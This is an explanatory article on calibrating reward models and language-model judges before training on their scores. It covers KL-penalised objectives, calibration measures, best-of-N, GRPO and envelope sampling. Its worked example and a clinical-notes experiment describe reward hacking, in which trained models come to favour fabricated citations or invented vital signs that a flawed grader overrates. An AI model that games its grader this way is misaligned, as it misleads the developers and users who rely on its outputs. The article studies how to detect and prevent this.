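# Calibrating reward models and automated graders before training on their scores

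## What happens to a score when a model is trained on it

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. During post-training, the stages that follow, it learns to imitate good answers to instructions, and developers then adjust it so that an automatic system gives its outputs higher scores. The best-known version of this last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with making the release of ChatGPT a success.

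A *grader* is any automatic system that scores a model's output. One kind is the reward model, a network trained on human or machine preferences to give an output a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual method: annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the network learns scores that predict their choices. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to rate an output. A pass/fail checker might run a program's tests or compare a final answer with a known one.

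Developers want to improve the *true reward*, not the score itself. The true reward is the quality of an output as careful human experts would judge it, and measuring it on every output of a training run costs too much. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer verifying a legal brief. *Calibration* is the agreement between a score and the true reward, in level and size as well as in order. Where the two disagree, training can raise the score through outputs that are no better, or are worse, which is called *reward hacking*. According to Lambert, when a run goes wrong, the score typically keeps rising while quality rises for a time and then falls. The stage when the score is still rising but the true reward is falling is called *over-optimisation*.

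Calibrating a grader before training means using a limited number of trusted human labels to look for such disagreements, then repairing them. How much harm a disagreement can do depends on how training uses the score. For the usual training objective, the ideal case has an exact solution.

### The objective and its optimum

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and each use of the model draws one of them. The model as it stands before a round of training is the *base policy* ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a rule that picks actions, here outputs). Training on a score moves probability from some outputs to others. The standard measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions q and p over outputs y,

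KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The KL divergence of q from p is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is under q than under p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it grows large when q often produces outputs that p almost never produces. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping p and q generally changes its value, though practitioners often call it one.

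The usual objective for a model q is then

J(q) = (mean score under q) − β · KL(q ‖ base)

The KL coefficient, β, sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the base policy. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a penalty of this kind. At β = 0 only the score counts, and the best possible model gives the top-scoring output every time. The inverse, 1/β, is the *optimisation pressure*. Some papers, including Dandapanthula et al., use β for the optimisation pressure instead.

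For any β above zero, and scores with an upper limit, J has a single best distribution. Multiply each output's base probability by the exponential of its score over β, and rescale so that the results add up to one:

tilt(y) = base(y) · exp( score(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ base(y) · exp( score(y)/β )

This is the *tilted distribution*. To see that it is the optimum, take any model q at all and write out its divergence from the tilt:

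KL(q ‖ tilt) = mean under q of [ log q(y) − log base(y) − score(y)/β + log Z ]

= KL(q ‖ base) − (mean score under q)/β + log Z

= log Z − J(q)/β

Rearranging gives

J(q) = β · [ log Z − KL(q ‖ tilt) ]

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J reaches its maximum, β · log Z, exactly when q equals the tilt. Dymetman (2026) gives this argument in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and draws a second consequence from it. The identity holds for every q, so maximising J over any restricted set of models means finding the member with the smallest KL(q ‖ tilt). The literature calls this the reverse KL divergence because the model in training comes first and the target second. Restricted sets are the practical case, since a network of limited capacity may be unable to reproduce the tilt.

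The exponential form is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it independently.

Two properties of the tilt matter for anyone who sets scores. Take two answers A and B to the same prompt. Under the tilt their odds are

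(odds of A against B in the base policy) × exp( (score of A − score of B)/β )

Only the differences between scores for the same prompt affect the trained model, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Multiplying every score by two has the same effect as halving β, so a grader that orders all outputs correctly but exaggerates the gaps between them will produce a different model from one that gets the gaps right.

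### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The first is plain and correct, and the second is thorough and better. The third is a worthless fabrication that cites convincing but nonexistent sources, yet the grader gives it full marks.

| Answer | Base probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.700 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thorough | 0.297 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
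| Fabricated | 0.003 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

On the base policy's outputs, this grader is exactly right 99.7% of the time and has an average error of 0.003. It also puts pairs of different answers from this policy in the correct order 98.6% of the time. A developer who validated it on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably accept it.

The table below applies the tilt formula at increasing pressure. The last column uses the fact that the divergence of the tilt from the base policy equals 1/β times the mean score under the tilt, minus log Z. This rearrangement appears in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

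| Pressure 1/β | Plain | Thorough | Fabricated | Mean score | Mean true reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.7% | 0.3% | 0.521 | 0.518 | 0 |
| 5 | 23.7% | 74.3% | 2.0% | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 5.7% | 88.8% | 5.4% | 0.788 | 0.734 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 64.4% | 35.5% | 0.871 | 0.516 | 2.19 |
| 40 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 0.994 | 0.026 | 5.52 |

At low pressure, the thorough answer displaces the plain one, as the designers of the training intended. The mean true reward is highest at a pressure of about 9. Beyond that point the plain answer has almost disappeared, and training shifts probability from the thorough answer to the fabrication, which scores 0.2 higher. At a pressure of 20, the model's mean true reward is slightly lower than the base policy's, although its mean score is 0.871 and the base policy's is 0.521. At 40, the model fabricates almost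 every time and its score is nearly perfect. The mean score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that column would think the run was successful.

The KL penalty applies throughout, but it is too weak to stop the model from favoring the fabricated answer. A model that gave only the fabricated answer would be 5.8 nats from the base policy, and one that gave only the thorough answer would be 1.2 nats from it. At a pressure of 40 (β = 0.025), the penalties for those distances are 0.15 and 0.03. The difference of 0.12 is smaller than the fabricated answer's 0.2 of extra score.

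The row for a pressure of 5 (β = 0.2) can also be used to check the identity. The tilt has a J of 0.617. A model that always gives the thorough answer has a higher mean score than the tilt, 0.8, but its J after the penalty is only 0.557. The base policy's J is 0.521. The reverse KL divergences of these two models from the tilt are 0.297 and 0.480 nats. Multiplying each divergence by β and subtracting the result from 0.617 gives the two values of J. The model that always answers thoroughly has a higher J than the base policy because it is closer to the tilt.

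In every row, the gap between mean score and mean true reward equals the share of fabricated answers, because the grader's only mistake is to score those answers too high by one. The size of this error stays fixed, but its weight in the average grows. The weight is 0.003 on the base policy, and the tilt multiplies it by an exponential of the score, which the error itself has inflated. The tilt therefore makes overscored outputs more common. It makes good answers with unduly low scores rarer, which wastes an opportunity, but those errors count for less in the average as the optimization pressure grows. An average over base outputs treats the two kinds of error alike, so a low average error on the base policy is weak evidence that a grader is safe to train on.

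Making a bad answer rarer in the base policy only modestly raises the pressure at which it overtakes a good one. In the example, the fabricated answer overtakes the thorough one at a pressure of about 23. If it were ten times rarer, with a base probability of 0.0003, it would still overtake at about 34.5. Each further factor of ten adds only another 11.5, because the effect of pressure is exponential. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a more general case. Their base policy gives a good output with probability 1 − ε and otherwise one of K bad ones, and their judge scores each bad output above the good one by a margin γ. The judge's mean squared error on the base policy is ε(1 + γ)², which is small whenever ε is. Yet the bad outputs together reach half of the probability once the pressure reaches log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ. This threshold is inversely proportional to γ but grows only logarithmically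 as ε shrinks.

### How actual methods relate to the tilt

A program cannot compute the tilt for a real language model by listing outputs, because Z sums over every possible text, but it can sample from the tilt. *Rejection sampling*, a classical method, draws an output from the base policy and accepts it with probability exp((score − highest possible score)/β). The accepted outputs follow the tilt exactly, as *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) notes for diffusion models, a class of generative models. At a pressure of 5, the rule accepts every fabricated answer in the example, 37% of the thorough ones and 5% of the plain ones. At 40, it still accepts every fabricated answer but only about one thorough answer in 3,000, and it discards more than 99% of all draws. Because rejection sampling wastes so many draws, practitioners use selection rules that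 need less computation.

The most common of these is *best-of-N*, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), if no two outputs tie, best-of-N multiplies an output's base probability by N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of base outputs that score no higher. Because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores and not their sizes, it achieves a somewhat lower score than the tilt for a given divergence. In a plotted example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it falls noticeably short of the best attainable trade-off until N is about 50. The paper also proposes a softened rule that picks among the N draws at random, with weights that rise exponentially with the score, and proves that its divergence from the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

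Best-of-N is less efficient than the tilt at raising a score, which can be an advantage when the score is faulty. In the three-answer example, best-of-16 has a mean score of 0.808 and a mean true reward of 0.761, at 1.2 nats from the base policy. The tilt at the same distance has a mean score of 0.810 but a true reward of only 0.719, because it is affected by the fabrication's extra 0.2 in score, while best-of-N is affected only by its rank. This advantage disappears as N grows, because the fabrication wins whenever it appears among the draws, which happens 4.7% of the time with 16 draws and 95% of the time with 1,000. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) says that a larger N generally brings both a higher score and a higher risk of reward hacking. Measuring the divergence does not always give a reliable warning. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024)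 shows that a common formula for it, log N − (N − 1)/N, can exceed the exact value without limit as N grows. For best-of-1,000 in the example, the formula gives 5.9 nats, while the exact figure is 5.4.

Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged, but *filtering followed by fine-tuning* trains it to imitate the selected outputs. Practitioners often call this rejection sampling too, although the selection is usually cruder than the classical rule. Lambert reports that successful implementations draw 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. With a pass/fail checker, the target is the base policy restricted to outputs that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that the tilt converges to it as β goes to zero. If a checker passed both the thorough and the fabricated answer, the filtered model would give them 99% and 1% of the probability, and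 more pressure could not move the tilt past that point because the two scores are equal. Fine-tuning approaches this target differently from J. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that it minimises KL(filtered model ‖ trained model), the opposite order from J, using a finite pool of samples that the model can overfit.

*Policy-gradient training* optimises J more directly. It samples outputs, called *rollouts*, from the current model, has the grader score them, and adjusts the network's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely, usually with a KL penalty. For pass/fail scores, *RL's Razor* (2025) describes the process as repeatedly restricting the current model to the outputs that pass, then moving the network towards that restricted distribution. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most widely used algorithm in early RLHF, limits the size of each update. Liu and colleagues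 describe it as an approximate way to solve the penalised objective.

Some departures from the ideal are systematic and would remain even with unlimited computing power. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular variant of PPO, includes a penalty designed to estimate KL(model ‖ base). But training follows the penalty's gradient, not its value, and *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that this is not the gradient of KL(model ‖ base). When the rollouts come from the current model, it is the gradient of KL(base ‖ model), so the optimum of GRPO is no longer the tilt. Other developers drop the penalty, as Dymetman notes, which leaves nothing in the objective to keep the model near the base policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore present the tilt as a simplifying assumption about post-training. The percentages in the table above describe the optimum under that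 assumption. A real run with the same β may stop well short of them, and the optimum of a run with no penalty is the top-scoring answer, here the fabricated one.

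## Deciding what the scores should mean

A score of 0.8 can be a forecast of an expert's rating, a position among the other answers to the same prompt, or just a number larger than 0.7. Each reading supports only some uses, so a developer has to choose one before collecting labels to check it. Calling a score "calibrated" doesn't specify the reading. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) point out that the RLHF literature uses the word in several senses, including one about the confidence that language models express in their own answers. Four senses matter for graders.

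### Four meanings of "calibrated"

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(score of A − score of B) ) )

A grader has *preference calibration* if people choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the gap between the two scores. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, 73% for the higher-scoring answer when the gap is 1, and 90% when it is 2.2. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes none of these predictions, so comparisons alone cannot show whether either answer is good.

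*Rating calibration* ties the score to an absolute level. Among outputs that receive a score of s, the true reward must average s:

mean( true reward, given score = s ) = s, for every s

When experts rate in categories, an average can hide disagreement. If half of them give five stars and half give one, the average is the same as if everyone had given three. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a stricter condition for categorical ratings. Their statistical model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and whenever it assigns a rating probability p, human raters should give that rating a fraction p of the time.

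In the running example, the plain and thorough answers' scores of 0.4 and 0.8 have perfect rating calibration. As Bradley–Terry scores, they predict that only 60% of people would prefer the thorough answer. If experts choose it nine times out of ten, preference calibration requires a gap of 2.2 instead of 0.4. Both gaps can be correct because preference scores reflect how reliably people pick one answer over another, which can differ from how much better it is. A typo might decide 99% of comparisons between two otherwise identical answers, which corresponds to a gap of 4.6. If half the annotators miss a dangerous error in a drug dose and choose at random, the safe answer wins 75% of the time, and the gap is only 1.1.

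*Rank calibration* replaces the score with the output's position among the base policy's outputs for the same prompt. With z drawn from the base policy,

rank(y) = P( score(z) < score(y) ) + ½ · P( score(z) = score(y) )

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the calibrated reward. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves it unchanged, and if no two outputs tie, the ranks of the base policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. Raw scores are rarely spread evenly. Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted a reward model's scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the plot departed clearly from a straight line, and the size of the departure varied between prompts. Some developers train on the ranks for this reason. However, the formula uses no human judgement. In the running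 example, the three answers have ranks of 0.35, 0.8485 and 0.9985, and the fabrication still ranks highest.

A pass/fail checker has no gaps or levels to calibrate, only *error rates* to measure:

sensitivity = P( pass, given an acceptable output )

false-pass rate = P( pass, given an unacceptable output )

A developer who knows both can correct for them, but both depend on which outputs the model produces. Suppose experts accept answers with a true reward of at least 0.6, and the checker passes answers that score at least 0.6. On the base policy, the false-pass rate is 0.4% because nearly all the unacceptable outputs are plain answers, which the checker rejects. Under the tilt at a pressure of 20, nearly all the unacceptable outputs are fabrications, which the checker passes, so the false-pass rate is 99.9%.

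### Measuring calibration

Suppose a reward model has scored 100 pairs of answers and experts have compared the same pairs. This table groups the pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher score | Pairs | Observed preference for the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 60% | 40 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| 1.39 | 80% | 40 | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| 2.94 | 95% | 20 | 16 of 20 (80%) |

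A *reliability diagram* plots the observed share against the predicted share, with one point for each group. A calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal. Here only the point for the closest pairs lies on it. The other two fall below it, so the reward model is overconfident when the gap is wide.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

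ECE = 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.80| + 0.2 × |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.07

Real predictions take many different values, so researchers first sort them into bins, often ten.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the experts preferred the higher-scoring answer and 0 if they did not. Computing it requires no bins. In the example it is 0.2205, the sum of two parts. The first, 0.0085, is the weighted average of (observed − predicted)² and measures miscalibration. The second, 0.212, is the weighted average of observed × (1 − observed) and measures the uncertainty that remains within each group.

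A constant prediction of 68%, the overall share, would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.2176, slightly better than the reward model's, even though it would assign the same probability to close and clear cases. A low ECE is therefore of little use without good accuracy.

The expected Brier score is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, so it can also serve as a training signal. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains language-model judges to state calibrated probabilities by basing their reward on either the Brier score or a logarithmic score. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. For a wrong prediction made with 95% confidence, the penalty is 0.90 under the Brier score and 3.0 under the logarithmic score. At 99.9% confidence, the penalties are 1.0 and 6.9.

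The order of the items within each preference pair can distort calibration measurements. The preference data in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always lists the preferred item second, so the paper's reliability diagrams cover only half the probability range. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair in both orders, with opposite labels.

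Published values are also hard to compare, because papers compute ECE for different events. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that ECE fell from 26.7% for a baseline to 5.2% for its best model on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, while accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. It computed ECE over three tiers of quality (bad, normal and good), not over pairs. Thies and colleagues instead used the probability that each of four candidate responses was the best. They found that better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but the link was weak for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in those tasks because a small slip can ruin the whole answer. They leave open how miscalibration affects a model fine-tuned on the scores.

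All these measures pool many prompts, so errors can cancel out. If a reward model's 80% predictions come true 70% of the time for code and 90% of the time for essays, it can look calibrated overall while being overconfident on code and underconfident on essays. Training compares outputs for the same prompt, so a developer should at least break the results down by type of prompt.

### The 2022 check at Anthropic

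Calibration measured on one set of outputs may not hold on another, as the running example shows. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic encountered the same limit with real reward models in an early study.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices between two replies from an assistant. On held-out comparisons, they plotted how often the reward model and the crowdworker preferred the same reply against the gap between the two replies' scores. A reward model trained and tested only on helpfulness followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. One trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues concluded that a given reward would correspond to a predictable rate of human preference, as long as the outputs resembled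 the training data and the scores stayed within the range they had checked.

Reinforcement learning tends to leave that range, and they found significant robustness failures at much higher scores. In one experiment, they split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against one of the reward models, using the other only as a monitor. The two agreed fairly well for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the monitor. Both reward models had learned from the same pool of crowdworkers and probably shared many blind spots, so their disagreement may understate the problem.

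The plot also measured calibration to crowdworkers, whose judgement can differ from careful experts'. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. On a separate set of test comparisons, the reward model made three confident mistakes, each time scoring a polished but misleading reply higher than an honest admission of ignorance. Bai and colleagues note that people had written the worst of these replies, so it probably differed from anything in the training data. Still, it resembles the fabricated answer in the running example, and a reward model that predicted these crowdworkers' preferences perfectly might give such an answer a top score.

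### Agreement on order, disagreement on size

Many studies validate a language-model judge by correlating its ratings with human ratings. But the correlation stays the same if the judge adds a constant to every rating or multiplies them all by the same positive factor, so it can't detect the two errors that rating calibration is meant to catch.

*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) gives an example of stretching. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, usually with meaningless variable names, and Asjad had a language model rewrite the result to make it readable. A second model rated the usefulness of both versions from 1 to 5, and a human who did not know the hypotheses did the same for 20 pairs. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human's, and both nearly always preferred the rewritten code. But the human's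 average rose by 1.25 points, from 3.00 to 4.25, while the judge's rose by 3.45, from 1.30 to 4.75, which is 2.8 times as much. They disagreed mostly about the original code.

With β = 1, the tilt would multiply the odds of the rewritten version by 31 using the judge's average gap and by 3.5 using the human's. Raising β by a factor of 2.8 would correct this if the judge's gap were always 2.8 times the human's, but it was 1.4 times for naming and 1.1 times for comments.

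This is weak evidence about the size of the error. The only rater was a volunteer with no reverse engineering experience, who gave the same rating only a quarter of the time when shown a pair again. Asjad therefore treats the result as a divergence between two unvalidated instruments, but notes that it appeared in 17 of the 20 pairs.

Other studies also found that judges can correlate with human raters without matching their scores. In *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executive decisions, a judge correlated with human evaluators more strongly than the evaluators did with one another. It also overrated the best models and underrated the worst, and the paper attributes the high correlation to this exaggerated spread. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people and judges often agreed on order when their absolute ratings differed. *Judge's Verdict*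 (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 judges, of which 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings. Only 27 of those 36 also passed a test of agreement with individual raters.

### What each training method responds to

Whether a shift or a stretch does harm depends on the training method. GRPO, a policy-gradient method, samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives each an *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes outputs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

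| Training method | Add a constant to all scores for a prompt | Multiply those scores by a positive constant | Reshape the scores but keep their order | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised training (the tilt) | No effect | Same as dividing β by the constant | Changes the result | Size of the gaps within a prompt |
| Best-of-N | No effect | No effect | No effect | Order within a prompt |
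| GRPO advantages | No effect | No effect | Changes the result, unless groups have two outputs | Relative size of the gaps within a prompt |
| Filtering at a fixed threshold | Can change which outputs pass | Can change which outputs pass | Can change which outputs pass | Absolute level near the threshold |

Best-of-N requires the least of the scores because it uses only their order. If a judge exaggerates every gap, the same output is still selected, so converting scores to ranks doesn't help. But the order has to be right among the highest-scoring outputs, where graders may be least reliable. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less accurate when both replies in a pair had high scores, partly because such pairs are hard to tell apart and partly because the training data contained few of them.

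GRPO needs the gaps between a prompt's scores to be in the right proportion to each other, but their scale doesn't matter. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* shows that in groups of two the advantages are always +1 and −1, so only the order counts. In very large groups, GRPO in effect divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation under the current model, so prompts where the scores barely differ push the model about as hard as prompts where they differ widely. For example, if three plain answers get equal scores and a thorough one scores higher, the advantages are −0.58 and +1.73 whether the thorough answer scores 0.8 or 0.41. If a judge's scores vary by a hundredth of a point for no reason, that variation can therefore affect training as strongly as a real difference in quality, so GRPO also needs a grader that gives equally good answers equal scores.

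The scale cancels out only for the total score, not for the individual rewards that are added to produce it. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when developers add several rewards together, rescaling one of them can change which outputs GRPO favours. If one grader scores correctness from 0 to 1 and another scores style from 0 to 10, style will usually dominate the sum.

For the tilt, the right calibration depends on what the developer wants to maximise. If the aim is the highest average quality, the score gaps within each prompt should match the gaps in true reward, because the objective J averages the scores. This is rating calibration with a free constant for each prompt. With preference-calibrated scores at β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of A against B by the odds that people prefer A to B, so a 90% preference multiplies them by nine. Comparison data cannot determine the constant for each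 prompt, but the tilt does not depend on it. However, how consistently people prefer one answer to another can be a poor guide to how much better it is, as with the typo and the drug dose.

Filtering at a threshold is the only method in the table that depends on the absolute level of the scores. If a judge rated all three answers in the running example 0.3 too low, the tilt and best-of-N would give the same results. But a filter that accepts scores of 0.6 and above would reject the thorough answer, now scored 0.5, and keep only the fabrication, now scored 0.7. Such a filter needs rating calibration around its cut-off, which preference data cannot provide. With a pass/fail checker, the developer instead needs its two error rates, and has to measure them again as training changes the outputs.

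## Choosing which outputs people should label

Trusted labels are scarce, so a developer has to choose which outputs experts should label. Labeling a random sample of the current model's outputs, the obvious choice, would probably fail in the running example. Only 0.3% of the base policy's answers are fabricated, so a sample of 200 would contain no fabricated answers with probability 0.997^200, or 0.55, and a grader checked against those labels would then look perfect. Finding at least one fabricated answer with probability 0.97 would take almost 1,200 labels.

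Labels are much more useful on the outputs of a model that has already trained on the uncorrected scores. At a pressure of 20, the tilt produces the fabrication 35.5% of the time, so eight labeled outputs include it with probability 1 − 0.645^8, or 0.97. If the developer then corrects the fabrication's score to zero and restarts from the base policy, the tilt at the same pressure gives the thorough answer 99.9% of the time, and the mean true reward rises from 0.516 to 0.80.

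Dandapanthula and colleagues base a labelling method, *envelope sampling*, on this idea. In their protocol, the developer picks a *query distribution*, has experts label n outputs sampled from it, uses the labels to correct the grader, and then trains the base policy on the corrected scores. In their theory, they leave the correction method open and study which query distribution is best.

### Coverage and regret

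The theory needs a measure of how much a faulty grader costs. Take the objective J with the true reward in place of the score. The *regret* is the J of the tilt on the true reward minus the J of the tilt on the corrected scores. With β as the KL coefficient, the first theorem is

regret ≤ 1/(2β) × coverage factor × recalibration error

The *recalibration error* is the variance of (true reward − corrected score) over the query distribution. Adding a constant to the corrected score changes neither this variance nor the tilted policy. The *coverage factor* measures how far training can move towards outputs that the labels rarely reach. Each blend of the corrected score and the true reward, in any proportion, gives a tilted version of the base policy. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, across all blends and outputs, of an output's probability under the tilted policy to its probability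 under the query distribution.

The proof starts from the identity for J, which implies that the regret equals β times the KL divergence of the tilt on the corrected scores from the tilt on the true reward. By calculus, this divergence equals 1/β² times a weighted sum, over the blends, of the error's variance under each blend's tilt. The weights add up to one half. Under each of these tilts, an output's probability is at most the coverage factor times its query probability, so each variance is at most the coverage factor times the recalibration error.

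If the labels in the running example come from the base policy and miss the fabrication, the recalibration error is only 0.003. At a pressure of 20, however, training makes the fabrication 118 times as common, so the coverage factor is 118. Since 1/(2β) is 10, the bound is 10 × 118 × 0.003, or about 3.5. The actual regret is 0.33, so the bound is loose.

### The envelope

Nobody can compute the coverage factor in advance, because it depends on the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore consider a class of possible reward functions and look for the query distribution with the smallest worst-case coverage factor. They construct the *envelope* by taking, for each output, the highest probability that any tilt in the class would give it, then rescaling these values to add up to one.

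The envelope is optimal because it minimizes the largest ratio of an output's highest probability to its query probability. For any query distribution, the largest ratio is at least the average ratio under that distribution, which equals the sum of all the highest probabilities. The envelope makes every ratio equal to this sum, so no distribution can have a smaller maximum. The theorem comes from Shtarkov's 1987 work on data coding.

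Their class contains the reward functions that lie close to the grader's score. The difference between the two may have a standard deviation of at most M over the outputs of the *judge-optimised model*, which is the model trained on the uncorrected scores. Its highest and lowest values may be at most S apart. If the judge-optimised model gives an output a probability of p, the envelope before rescaling is

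envelope(y) = p / ( p + (1 − p) · exp(−σ/β) ), where σ is the smaller of M/√(p(1 − p)) and S

Here σ is the largest amount by which the grader could have underrated this output relative to all the others. In the running example, M = 0.5 and S = 1 are just wide enough to include the true reward. With these values and a pressure of 20, the envelope gives each of the three answers almost exactly a third.

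The envelope is no better than the tilt at finding the fabrication, which the tilt produces slightly more often, but it also helps find answers the grader underrates. The tilt gives the plain answer only 0.05% of the time, so if the grader had badly underrated that answer, labels from the tilt would almost never reveal it. Labels from the base policy would reveal that error at once but miss the fabrication, while labels from the envelope would reveal both.

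To sample from the envelope, a developer can draw an output from the judge-optimised model, compute its probability p, and accept it with probability

exp(−S/β) / ( p + (1 − p) · exp(−σ/β) )

This rule accepts rarer outputs more readily and needs no further training, but it becomes too slow to use when S/β is large. In simulations with only five possible outputs and a pressure of 2, Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate that accepting one output would take about 240,000 draws in one setting and 13 million in another. They also give a bonus that rises as p falls, and training on the score plus this bonus produces the envelope directly. This worked in small problems where they could list every output, though some standard optimisers stalled at high pressure. A version for real language models has not yet been demonstrated.

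The guarantee assumes that the true reward and the corrected score both lie within the chosen limits, which Dandapanthula and colleagues concede a developer typically cannot verify. In their experiment with clinical notes, they set S to give an acceptance rate of about 80%, which required a value of at least 2. All the scores lay between 0 and 1, so limits this wide exclude none of them. The limits also make the bound numerically useless, because at the experiment's pressure of 10 the worst-case coverage factor would be nearly 400 million. The theory gives a reason for the choice of notes in this experiment, but the evidence that the choice works has to come from the results.

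### How many labels rare errors require

In the earlier case of K overrated bad outputs with a total base probability of ε, suppose each label corrects only the score of the output labeled, and the pressure is high enough for the errors to matter. The developer then has to find nearly all K bad outputs, and random draws often repeat ones already found. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that any query distribution needs on the order of K·log K labels. The envelope succeeds with that order of labels, while the base policy needs about 1/ε times as many, which is more than 300 times as many if ε is 0.003, as in the running example.

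This case differs from practice in two ways, which have opposite effects on the number of labels needed. A real correction usually generalises, and one labelled fabrication might lead to a rule that covers thousands of others, so fewer labels would be needed. But a language model also has an enormous number of rare, harmless outputs, and the envelope spreads labels over these too, because nothing distinguishes them from bad ones before an expert looks. In simulations where the grader overrated four bad outputs by different amounts, the envelope needed 16 labels to remove more than 90% of the regret when there was one good output, 32 when there were five, and 64 when there were thirteen.

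### The clinical notes experiment

In the first of two experiments with language models, a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. A Qwen3-8B model graded the notes with a rubric that rewarded completeness, including documented vital signs, so it overrated notes with made-up vital signs. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and four other exact readings, and the grader gave it full marks.

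Dandapanthula and colleagues gave eight labelled notes to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rewrote the rubric to fix the disagreements it found. They then trained the note-writing model on the new scores with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. They did this three times for each source of labels. The table gives the share of notes with at least three invented vital signs and the average quality rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model's figures were 1.6% and 0.651.

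| Source of the eight labelled notes | Invented vital signs, 64 updates | Quality, 64 updates | Invented vital signs, 128 updates | Quality, 128 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 15.1% | 0.589 | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 0.666 | 1.0% | 0.658 |
| Judge-optimised model | 0.5% | 0.680 | – | – |

After 32 updates, the rate was 0.5% with both base-policy and envelope labels, so the first rubric's weakness appeared only with more training. Envelope labels prevented the damage but did little to improve the notes, whose quality of 0.658 was hardly distinguishable from the untrained model's 0.651.

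The envelope's reweighting was unnecessary here (see the table's last row). Labelling the judge-optimised model's outputs without reweighting them worked at least as well, with about one fewer unsupported claim per note. Of the 24 notes each method picked, 17 were the same. The benefit came from labelling outputs that training had already pushed towards high scores.

All six rewritten rubrics added rules against unsupported content, which also complicates the explanation that base-policy labels simply miss the error. The rubrics based on envelope labels gave the minimum score for invented vital signs, while those based on base-policy labels only capped or reduced the score. At least part of the difference in training therefore came from how severely the rubrics penalized the error.

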